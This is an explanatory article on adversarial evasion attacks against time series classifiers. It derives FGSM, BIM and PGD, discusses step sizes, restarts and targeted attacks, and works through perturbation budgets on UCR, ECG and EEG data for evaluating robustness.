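# Adversarial attacks on time series classifiers: FGSM, PGD, autoencoder detection and adversarial training

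## Time series classifiers and adversarial examples

A time series classifier assigns a label to an ordered sequence of measurements. It might label a heartbeat recording as normal or abnormal, or engine noise as faulty or normal. An adversarial attack deliberately makes small changes to the measurements so that the classifier assigns the wrong label. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) added a small computed disturbance to a spectrograph of Robusta coffee beans that a neural network had labelled correctly. The network then labelled the beans Arabica. Arabica sells for more, so a dishonest trader could in principle use such a change to pass Robusta off as Arabica in a food-control test.

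The horizontal axis of a spectrograph is wavelength, not time. The methods described here still apply because they require only a list of numbers in a fixed order.

Research on adversarial examples began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly perceptible change, computed by maximising the network's prediction error, could make a network misclassify a picture, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a fast way to compute such changes in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and a large literature on images followed. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who attacked a deep network on 85 time series datasets in 2019, knew of only one earlier attack on general time series classification. Oregi, Del Ser, Perez and Lozano published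 that attack in 2018, and it targeted a nearest-neighbour classifier on a single simulated dataset. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) still describes the field as emerging compared with image recognition.

### Series, networks and datasets

A univariate series of length $T$ is an ordered list of real numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, with one reading from a single sensor at each time step. A multivariate series has $M$ channels recorded together, so it forms an $M \times T$ table. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), a study from the particle physics laboratory CERN, covers a multivariate example in which a classifier labels successive windows of two beam-loss signals.

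A neural classifier turns the series into $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class, and a final softmax layer converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

Convolutional and recurrent networks process a series differently. A convolutional network slides short filters along the series. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, 2020) gives a simple example, a filter with values $(\frac13, \frac13, \frac13)$ that computes a three-step moving average. Training finds filter values that help distinguish the classes. Because the network applies the same filter at every step, it can detect a pattern wherever it occurs in the series. The ResNet in the coffee example stacks nine convolutional layers, averages their output over time and feeds the averages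 to a softmax layer. A recurrent network processes the series one step at a time, updating a hidden state using the current measurement and the previous state.

Attacks on time series classifiers usually target convolutional networks. Mohammadi Foumani, Miller and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Learning for Time Series Classification and Extrinsic Regression* that only a few studies have used recurrent networks for classification, partly because their training gradients tend to vanish or explode on long series. In *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning*, Pagliaro and Anzalone (2026) call InceptionTime, an ensemble of convolutional networks, the de facto deep-learning benchmark.

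Most experiments on attacks and defences use the UCR archive, a public collection of univariate classification datasets that Eamonn Keogh's group at the University of California, Riverside, started in 2002 with 16 datasets. It grew to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018. Each dataset has a fixed split into training and test series, so researchers can compare results exactly. In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), Dau, Bagnall and colleagues acknowledge as weaknesses that the patterns are neatly aligned and mostly of equal length, that every series belongs to exactly one class with no option for "unknown", and that many of the datasets are small. Coffee, for example, has 28 training and 28 test series, each 286 steps long, according to *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023). Dau and colleagues count it among twelve "solved" datasets on which at least one algorithm reaches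 100% accuracy.

The scaling of the archive's data affects how large a given adversarial perturbation is relative to the series. The older datasets are z-normalised, meaning that each series has had its mean subtracted and been divided by its standard deviation. Dau and colleagues defend this with a dataset of hand movements on video, where without normalisation a slight change in camera zoom would ruin any classifier that relied on absolute height. But *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) notes that some of the 43 datasets added in 2018 have not been normalised. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in a z-normalised series, but in a raw series it is a tenth of the sensor's unit, which could be very large or negligible compared with the signal.

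How well an attack or defence appears to work also depends on which datasets its inventors chose. Dau and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing them. It beat the standard baseline on all 20 hand-picked datasets, but on the full set of 85 it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66.

The UEA archive, with 30 datasets, was long the counterpart for multivariate data. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) expands it to 133 distinct problems.

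### The loss and its two gradients

Training needs a number for how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is cross-entropy,

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j \ln \hat{y}_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. All but one term drop out, so the loss is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69; at 0.1 it is 2.30.

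The loss depends on the network's weights and the input series. Training holds the series fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step against it to reduce the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one entry per time step (and per channel, if there are several), and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change as that measurement increased. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

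A classifier small enough to work by hand shows the difference. Suppose it has two classes and no hidden layers. It multiplies a four-step series by four weights, adds up the products to get a score $s$, and gives Robusta the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is what softmax amounts to with two classes. Let the series be $x = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the weights $w = (0.8, -0.4, 0.2, -0.6)$. Then $s = 2$, $p = 0.88$, and if the beans really are Robusta, the loss is 0.127. The gradients are

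$$\nabla_w L = -(1-p)\,x = (-0.12,\ 0.12,\ -0.12,\ 0.12)$$

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,w = (-0.095,\ 0.048,\ -0.024,\ 0.072)$$

The input gradient tells the attacker that lowering the first measurement does the most damage and that the third hardly matters.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues define an adversarial example as a series $x'$ that gets a different label from the original $x$ and lies close to it:

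$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the predicted label, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The formula requires only that the label change. In practice, the classifier must also label $x$ correctly to begin with. Otherwise, an "attack" on a two-class problem could turn a wrong answer into a right one.

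An attacker can search for an adversarial series by looking for the smallest change that flips the label, or by fixing a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ and raising the loss as much as possible within it. FGSM and PGD, the gradient attacks that *GENADA* (2026) still describes as standard baselines, use a fixed budget.

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the perturbation $\eta = x' - x$ as a single number. For example, $\eta$ could be $(-0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ 0.2)$.

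| Norm | Rule | Size of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | largest absolute change at any step | 0.2 |
| $L_2$ | square root of the sum of squares | $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.04} = 0.3$ |
| $L_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | $0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5$ |

The choice of norm determines how an attacker can change a series. An $L_1$ budget of 0.5 allows a spike of 0.5 at one step if no other step changes. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2 rules out that spike but allows every step to change by up to 0.2, however long the series. A value such as $\epsilon = 0.2$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm. Most work on time series uses $L_\infty$, and with several channels the limit can apply to each channel at each step, as it does in the CERN study.

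Adding $\eta$ to the four-step series lowers the score from 2 to 1.68 and the probability of Robusta from 0.88 to 0.84. The loss rises from 0.127 to 0.171, but the label does not change, so this is not an adversarial example. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker can lower the score by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $2\epsilon$. Flipping the label would therefore take an $\epsilon$ above 1, a full standard deviation, which is too large to count as a small change.

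A longer series makes this kind of classifier easier to attack. If the series has 286 steps, as in Coffee, and the average absolute weight is still 0.5, the attacker can lower the score by $143\epsilon$. With a starting score of 2, an $\epsilon$ just above 0.014 is then enough to flip the prediction. The change at each step is too small to notice, but the effects on the score add up. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this linear behaviour, rather than the networks' nonlinearity, is the main cause of adversarial examples. Deep networks are only roughly linear, and only near a given input, so this arithmetic illustrates the effect but doesn't predict how much any real model's score will change.

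Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test series that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack at a stated budget. On Coffee, the ResNet of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 50% against FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Coffee has 28 test series, so the classifier made 14 errors under attack, and one error more or fewer would change robust accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Robust accuracy measured with one attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack within the same budget, because a better attack could cause more errors.

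### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights, so they can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker has two main ways to work without this information.

One way to attack a classifier is to query it. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) treated image networks as an oracle. They submitted altered images, observed the outputs, and found that changing one pixel or a small set of pixels could expose a weakness. This method needs repeated access to the deployed system, which its owner may be able to limit or at least notice.

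The other is to attack a surrogate model and rely on the same perturbations fooling the target. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues computed perturbations on their ResNet and found that the altered series also fooled a different convolutional network, though both networks were trained on the same data, which a real attacker might not have. A surrogate also helps against classifiers without a convenient gradient. Karim and colleagues, whose work the handwriting study summarises, trained a network to imitate classical time series classifiers and used it as the surrogate, so choosing a non-neural classifier does not by itself prevent gradient attacks.

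Attacks on a defended classifier can be defence-unaware, using only the classifier, or defence-aware, using both the classifier and its defence. If the defence is a detector, such as an autoencoder that flags series it cannot reconstruct well, a defence-aware attacker looks for a series that is misclassified and also passes the detector.

A white-box attack does not necessarily take the defence into account. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, which ought to include any detector. Yet an experimenter can compute exact gradients through the classifier and reasonably call the attack white-box, even if it ignores the detector. High detection rates under those conditions are little evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who knows about it. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues warned in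 2019, citing a survey of the image literature, that most detectors remain vulnerable to attacks designed to fool them.

### Where someone could alter the data

An attacker could interfere with the thing being measured, the sensor, the link that carries the readings, the database that stores them, or the code that prepares them for the classifier. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues describe several cases. A household could alter its smart-meter readings, which typically go to the supplier at least once a day, to disguise one appliance as another or to hide electricity theft. Someone could tamper with medical records where an algorithm decides on reimbursement. Those responsible for a dangerous road defect could change the data from road sensors, and a carmaker could alter engine readings to hide a fault. The coffee trader would have to alter the recorded spectrograph, since the beans themselves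 stay the same.

These scenarios are hypothetical. In the experiments, the researchers changed stored test files and could alter the value at every time step. They also cite the diesel emissions scandal as a real case of this kind of attack, but the comparison is loose. Carmakers were suspected of switching on emission controls during laboratory tests, which changes the exhaust itself and requires no gradient.

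An attacker's control over the input depends on where they intervene. Someone who can write to the array just before it reaches the classifier can apply a computed perturbation exactly. A perturbation introduced earlier has to survive every step in between. Z-normalisation, for instance, removes any constant offset or change of scale applied to a whole raw signal. Interfering with the physical process is harder still, because few attackers could set an engine's vibration to chosen values at 500 consecutive time steps.

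All of this happens after training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls such deployment-time attacks evasion and distinguishes them from poisoning, where the attacker interferes with training by controlling some of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. FGSM and PGD are evasion attacks. They leave the classifier unchanged and cause it to mislabel only the altered series, whereas poisoning makes the model itself faulty, so it may mislabel series that nobody has altered. Adversarial training also puts perturbed series into the training set, but the defender adds them, with their correct labels, to make the classifier harder to fool.

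## Computing FGSM and PGD attacks on a series

It is impractical to find the exact perturbation that raises a deep network's loss the most within a fixed $L_\infty$ bound. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) approximate it using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input series. FGSM computes this gradient once, at the original series, and takes a single step. PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one.

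### Deriving FGSM

Write $g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$ for the input gradient at the original series. Close to $x$, the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation $\eta$:

$$L(x + \eta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\,\eta_t$$

The attacker can't change $L(x, y)$, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible with $|\eta_t| \leq \epsilon$ at every step. This is easy because the limit applies to each time step separately. Where $g_t$ is positive, the best choice is $\eta_t = \epsilon$. Where it is negative, the best choice is $\eta_t = -\epsilon$. Either way the step adds $\epsilon|g_t|$ to the loss. Putting the steps together gives

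$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)), \qquad x' = x + \eta,$$

with a predicted rise in the loss of $\epsilon \sum_t |g_t|$. Goodfellow and colleagues published this result in 2014 and gave the method its name. It needs one pass of backpropagation per series, whereas the attack that Szegedy and colleagues had used a year earlier ran a costly optimisation for every input.

Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so a measurement that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. This doesn't weaken the attack under an $L_\infty$ budget, because changing one measurement less doesn't allow larger changes to the others. An $L_2$ budget does allow that trade-off, and the same derivation gives a perturbation proportional to the gradient, $\eta = \epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$.

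When a series has several channels, the attacker takes the sign of the gradient at every time step in every channel. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (2025) applies FGSM in this way to radio signals with two channels of 1,024 samples each.

### A linear example

Take a two-class classifier with no hidden layers and no bias. Its weights are $w = (0.8, -0.5, 0.3, -0.6)$ and the series is $x = (0.9, 0.4, -0.2, 0.3)$. The score is

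$$s = 0.72 - 0.20 - 0.06 - 0.18 = 0.28,$$

and a positive score means class A, which is the correct label. The classifier gives A a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-0.28}) = 0.57$. The input gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\,w = (-0.34, 0.22, -0.13, 0.26)$, so FGSM lowers the first and third measurements and raises the second and fourth.

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Attacked series | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
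| 0 | (0.90, 0.40, −0.20, 0.30) | 0.28 | A |
| 0.10 | (0.80, 0.50, −0.30, 0.40) | 0.06 | A |
| 0.15 | (0.75, 0.55, −0.35, 0.45) | −0.05 | B |

The absolute weights add up to 2.2, so the attack lowers the score by $2.2\epsilon$. The label flips once $\epsilon$ passes $0.28/2.2$, or about 0.127.

FGSM is exact for a classifier like this one. The score is linear in the series and the loss rises whenever the score falls, so no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about logistic regression. In their test on handwritten 3s and 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

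Random noise of the same size is much less likely to flip the label. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change at $\epsilon = 0.15$, only one of the 16 possible patterns, the FGSM pattern, flips the label.

### Why length helps the attacker, and when it doesn't

If a series has $n$ steps and the average absolute weight is $m$, the attack moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. Random changes of the same amplitude mostly cancel, so if the weights are all of similar size, they typically move the score by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. At 286 steps, the length of a Coffee series, the attack therefore moves the score about 17 times as far as random changes do.

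The earlier calculation for a series of that length also gave a smaller budget for flipping the label, but it held the clean score fixed, so the argument is only a heuristic. Repeating the four weights and four measurements above ten times raises the sum of the absolute weights to 22, but it also raises the score tenfold, to 2.8. The break-even budget is therefore still $2.8/22$, or about 0.127. Length helps the attacker only if the sum of the absolute weights grows faster than the clean score. Many networks also average their features over time before classifying, as the ResNet in the coffee example does. Each measurement then tends to have less influence in a longer series, which offsets the larger number of measurements.

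There is some evidence that series length matters in practice. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that networks trained on short series were harder to fool, and suggested that an attacker can add less total perturbation when there are fewer points. ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have only 24 steps, was the second-hardest dataset for both of their attacks. But the datasets also differ in other ways. Three of the six hardest were simulated, so the origin of the data may matter too.

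Deep networks pose another problem for FGSM, which assumes that the loss stays roughly linear out to the edge of the budget. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on piecewise-linear networks. An original input and its FGSM version usually lay on different linear pieces, and the output changed slope more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper argues that this refutes the linear explanation of adversarial examples. FGSM often succeeds even when its assumption fails, but a single step of the full $\epsilon$ may overshoot. The obvious remedy is to recompute the gradient along the way.

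### BIM and PGD step by step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced FGSM's single step with several smaller ones and called this the basic iterative method (BIM). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the same loop as projected gradient descent, a standard algorithm for optimisation under a constraint, and started it from a random point inside the budget, which gives the PGD attack. Both attacks need a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $K$ as well as the budget.

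1. Start at the original series for BIM, $x^{(0)} = x$. For PGD, add to each measurement a random number drawn uniformly from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current series, $\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)$.
3. Move every measurement by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every measurement to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.
5. Go back to step 2 until $K$ steps are complete, or stop as soon as the label changes if one success is enough.
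6. Keep the best series met along the way. This is a misclassified one if there was any, and otherwise the one with the highest loss.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\!\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y))\right),$$

where clipping a value $v$ at time step $t$ gives $\min(x_t + \epsilon,\ \max(x_t - \epsilon,\ v))$. In the linear example, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the first measurement goes from 0.90 to 0.85 and then to 0.80. The third step would take it to 0.75, and clipping puts it back at 0.80. Clipping always refers to the original series. If the attacker clipped relative to the previous iterate, the perturbation could grow without limit.

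The published formulas leave out step 6 and return the last series, as in Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' version of BIM for time series. The last series is often, but not always, the best one.

The original image version also clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 255. A z-normalised series has no such range, so code written for images can cause problems. For example, the BIM in Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, requires inputs between 0 and 1. Clipping a z-normalised series to that range would set every value below its mean to zero, and the resulting errors would have little to do with the attack.

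Kurakin and colleagues point out that none of these methods is guaranteed to succeed, so the attacker has to run the perturbed series through the classifier to see whether the label changed.

### Why iteration helps on a curved loss

On a linear classifier, the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere, so BIM takes several steps to reach the same point that FGSM reaches in one. Iteration helps when the loss is curved within the perturbation budget.

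Suppose that the attacker can shift a single measurement by $d$, with a budget of 0.1, and that the loss varies as

$$L(d) = \sin(40d).$$

(A real cross-entropy loss can't be negative, but adding a constant would fix that without affecting the attack.) At $d = 0$ the loss is 0 and its slope is positive, so FGSM jumps to $d = 0.1$, where the loss is $\sin 4 = -0.76$. The attack has lowered the loss and made the classifier more confident in the right label.

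BIM with steps of 0.01 takes a different course:

| Step | $d$ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.39 | positive |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.72 | positive |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.93 | positive |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | negative |

The loss peaks at $d = \pi/80$, about 0.0393. At 0.04 the slope has just turned negative, so the fifth step goes back to 0.03, the sixth returns to 0.04, and the attack keeps alternating between the two. It ends at 0.04 after ten steps, with a loss of almost exactly 1, but at 0.03 after eleven, with a loss of 0.93. An attacker who keeps the best iterate gets the higher loss in both cases.

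The example also shows that a stronger attack can use less of its budget. FGSM moves every measurement with a non-zero gradient by the full $\epsilon$, while BIM can move some of them by less. Kurakin and colleagues saw a related effect on photographs. BIM fooled the network more often than FGSM at budgets below 48 of the 255 pixel levels, but larger budgets did not make BIM more effective. FGSM kept getting more damaging up to 128, by which point even a human viewer could not make out the content of the picture.

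### Step size and number of steps

The number of steps times the step size must at least equal the budget $\epsilon$. Otherwise the attack, starting from the original series, can't reach the edge of the allowed range, and the experiment tests only smaller perturbations than the stated $\epsilon$. The total is easy to calculate because the sign step moves a measurement by exactly $\alpha$ whatever the size of the gradient, which is why Mądry and colleagues preferred it.

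Kurakin and colleagues moved pixels one level at a time and ran the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$ steps, so a budget of 8 levels got ten steps. *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.iter_fgsm_attack*, part of a speech toolkit by Villalba (2020), generalises the second rule to $1.25\,\epsilon/\alpha$ steps of size $\alpha$. The extra quarter is useful because, if $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ add up to exactly $\epsilon$, a measurement reaches the edge of the budget only when its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. A single reversal leaves it $2\alpha$ short. *GENADA* allows any step size from $\epsilon/K$ to $\epsilon$, and the smallest leaves no room for a reversal.

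Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) show how much the rule matters in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They attacked a small neural network that detects network intrusions from z-normalised features. The data are tabular rather than time series, but the attack is the same. They ran PGD for ten steps at each of five step sizes and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower average means a stronger attack.

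| Attack | Distance ten steps can cover | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | (one jump of $\epsilon$) | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD beat FGSM only at the two step sizes large enough to cover the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev treat ten steps of 0.01 as enough for a budget of 0.30, although these cover only 0.10. They describe PGD's weakness as specific to z-normalised tables, but the same limit applies to any kind of data. Someone who sees PGD do less damage than FGSM should check the step size before concluding anything about the classifier.

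Steps can also be too large. On the sine curve, a step of 0.05 goes to $d = 0.05$, where the loss is 0.91, and the next step returns to $d = 0$. If the step is more than twice the budget, every step moves a measurement from one edge of the allowed range to the other, and the attack never reaches the values in between. *ReLATE+* (2025), a study of attacks on time series classifiers, lists two refinements of the basic loop. AutoPGD adapts the step size as it runs, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) carries over part of the previous steps' direction so that the attack is less likely to get stuck at a poor maximum.

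More PGD steps usually make the attack stronger, with diminishing returns. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network that they had trained to resist attacks on small colour photographs. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. They report that other settings gave no significant further decrease. Computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, since each step needs its own pass of backpropagation.

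### Random starts and restarts

A random start lets the attack find maxima that it would miss from the original series. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) says that this makes PGD stronger and more reliable than BIM, although a single PGD run can still do worse. For example, the sine curve has a second, lower maximum at the edge of the budget, at $d = -0.1$, where the loss is 0.76. The 30% of uniform random starts that fall below about −0.039 move to that edge and stay there, whereas BIM, starting from 0, always reaches the higher maximum.

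Restarts solve this by running PGD from several random points and counting the series as broken if any run succeeds. On the sine curve, three random starts all miss the higher peak only about 3% of the time. Including the original series as a starting point adds little computation and covers cases like this one.

It is less clear how much restarts help on a real network. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that one run is nearly as good as many. But in their test of a network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits, 20 restarts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% for a 40-step attack and from 91.8% to 89.3% for a 100-step attack. The two findings are compatible because a small difference in loss can change the label of an input near the boundary between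 classes. Both come from images, and networks trained on a few dozen series may behave differently.

With a random start, the attack may also need more steps. A measurement that starts at one edge of the budget has to move $2\epsilon$ to reach the other, so $K\alpha$ should be at least $2\epsilon$ for the attack to reach every point in the budget from every start.

### Which label to attack

The attacks so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims for a particular one. It puts the target label into the loss and moves against the gradient, so the plus sign in the update becomes a minus:

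$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\!\left(x^{(k)} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y_{\text{target}}))\right)$$

Kurakin and colleagues introduced this targeted version because untargeted attacks on photographs often produced uninteresting mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks take the same steps, because raising the loss for Robusta and lowering the loss for Arabica give the same signs. The choice matters when a dataset has dozens of classes, or when an attacker benefits from only one of the wrong labels. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) uses targeted PGD and selects the settings on a validation set, trying 100, 200 and 300 steps and step sizes from 0.001 to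 1.0. This search is sensible because the best step size depends on the network and the data.

An untargeted attack also needs a label to move away from, which can be the true label or the one the classifier predicts. The choice matters only when the classifier is already wrong. An attack on the predicted label may then correct the mistake, so robust accuracy can be higher with predicted labels. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues didn't use the test labels. CleverHans, the library they adapted, uses the model's prediction when the user supplies no label, according to its *attacks module* documentation. The simplest way to avoid the ambiguity is to leave any series the classifier already misclassifies unaltered and count it as an error.

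Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, nevertheless recommend the predicted label for FGSM tests of a classifier trained on FGSM examples. They found that an image network trained this way scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. A single step computed from the true label changes the image so predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation, an effect they call label leaking. It disappeared when they used the predicted label or an iterative attack, so it is hardly a concern for PGD.

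### Published settings at a budget of 0.1

Three studies of UCR data used the same budget, $\epsilon = 0.1$, but their other settings differed widely. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues left the other BIM settings at the library's defaults. *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, 2023) reports these defaults as 10 steps of 0.05, and used 10 steps of 0.01 for its own PGD and MIM attacks. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) used steps of 0.0005 for BIM and PGD over 1,000 "epochs", which presumably means 1,000 steps. The last column of the table applies each setting to the sine curve, starting from $d = 0$.

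| Study | Steps × step size | Distance covered | Final loss on $\sin(40d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | 10 × 0.05 | $5\epsilon$ | 0 (best on the way: 0.91) |
| Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar | 10 × 0.01 | $1\epsilon$ | 1.00 |
| Han | 1,000 × 0.0005 | $5\epsilon$ | 1.00 |

Steps of 0.05 reach the edge of the budget in two moves, but they are coarse. If the attack starts from the original series, each measurement can take only five values, because it either stays the same or changes by 0.05 or 0.1 in either direction. The sine curve is a hard test for such coarse steps. On real data, BIM with these steps still did more damage than FGSM on average.

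Steps of 0.01 work well on the sine curve because its peak lies well inside the budget. They work badly when the best perturbation lies at the edge, since ten steps cover exactly $\epsilon$. If PGD starts uniformly at random and the classifier is linear, only half of the measurements reach the best edge, and the score moves on average by three quarters as much as with FGSM. In the four-step example, the score falls by an average of 0.165, compared with 0.22 for FGSM. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar chose the smaller step to test their detector on subtler attacks. As a result, some of the altered series may no longer fool the classifier.

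Han's settings avoid both problems. A measurement can reach the edge of the budget in 200 of the 1,000 steps, and the small step size lets it settle close to a peak anywhere within the budget. But each series takes 1,000 passes of backpropagation, a hundred times as many as in the other two studies. Han says the settings keep the attacks stealthy, but the small step alone doesn't do that, because the budget is still 0.1 and a measurement whose gradient keeps its sign will still end up at the edge.

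### BIM, iterative FGSM and PGD as names

Authors and software use these names loosely. Mądry and colleagues describe multi-step FGSM as "essentially" projected gradient descent. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (2019) credits PGD to Kurakin and colleagues and gives the BIM formula for it, while *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024) calls PGD an iterative version of FGSM. *GENADA* mentions iterative FGSM, BIM and PGD as if they were three attacks, although the first two are the same. Han's PGD starts within 0.001 of the original series, a hundredth of the budget, so it is practically BIM.

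The libraries also share code between the attacks. In CleverHans, BIM is a special case of the PGD class. The Foolbox documentation page *Gradient-based attacks* lists the random start as optional. Foolbox also offers a binary search that adjusts the budget and step size automatically. With that search on, the user's $\epsilon$ is only a starting value, so the result doesn't measure robust accuracy at that budget.

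The same attack with the same settings can give different results in different software. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* ran untargeted PGD on CERN's beam-loss classifier through two libraries, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, taking gradients through the normalisation and padding steps both times. Robust accuracy was 79.4% with Foolbox and 83.8% with the Toolbox, a difference of 13 of the 296 test windows. Different random starts or stopping rules could produce a gap of that size. An evaluator using only the Toolbox would have overestimated the classifier's robustness by at least 4.4 percentage points.

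## Choosing a realistic size and shape of perturbation

On a z-normalised series, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move every measurement by up to a tenth of that series' standard deviation. The budget has no unit, so an evaluator has to multiply it by the standard deviation of the raw series to judge whether the change is small in practice.

### A budget of 0.1 in millivolts

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage. In *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*, Clifford, Liu and colleagues (2017) released 8,528 ECG recordings labelled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms or noise. The device took 300 measurements a second, so a 30-second recording has 9,000 measurements.

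Suppose one recording has a standard deviation of 0.2 mV, which is plausible if the tall spike in each heartbeat reaches about 1 mV. A budget of 0.1 standard deviations then allows a change of up to 0.02 mV at each measurement, or 2% of the spike's height. But the P wave, a small bump before the spike, may be only 0.1 mV high, so the same change would be 20% of its height. The P wave matters because some methods detect atrial fibrillation by its absence.

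A fixed $\epsilon$ allows larger changes to noisier recordings, because its value in millivolts scales with each recording's standard deviation. If a loose electrode adds 2 mV to the signal for one second of a 30-second recording, the standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 0.41 mV. The budget in millivolts then roughly doubles for all 9,000 measurements, including those the fault didn't affect.

The alternative is to set the budget in raw units. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network trained on these ECGs with a budget of 10 in the units of the data files. They don't give the voltage, but if one unit is a microvolt, the budget is 0.01 mV.

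Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, used both kinds of budget to test detectors of epileptic seizures in brain recordings. To imitate poor electrode contact, they added noise with a peak of 50, 100 or 200 microvolts. For FGSM they used 1%, 5% or 10% of each channel's standard deviation, which makes the budget comparable between detectors that normalise their input and one that takes raw microvolts. In one example, a 5% perturbation raised a detector's seizure probability from 0.05 to 0.89 on a stretch of recording with no seizure.

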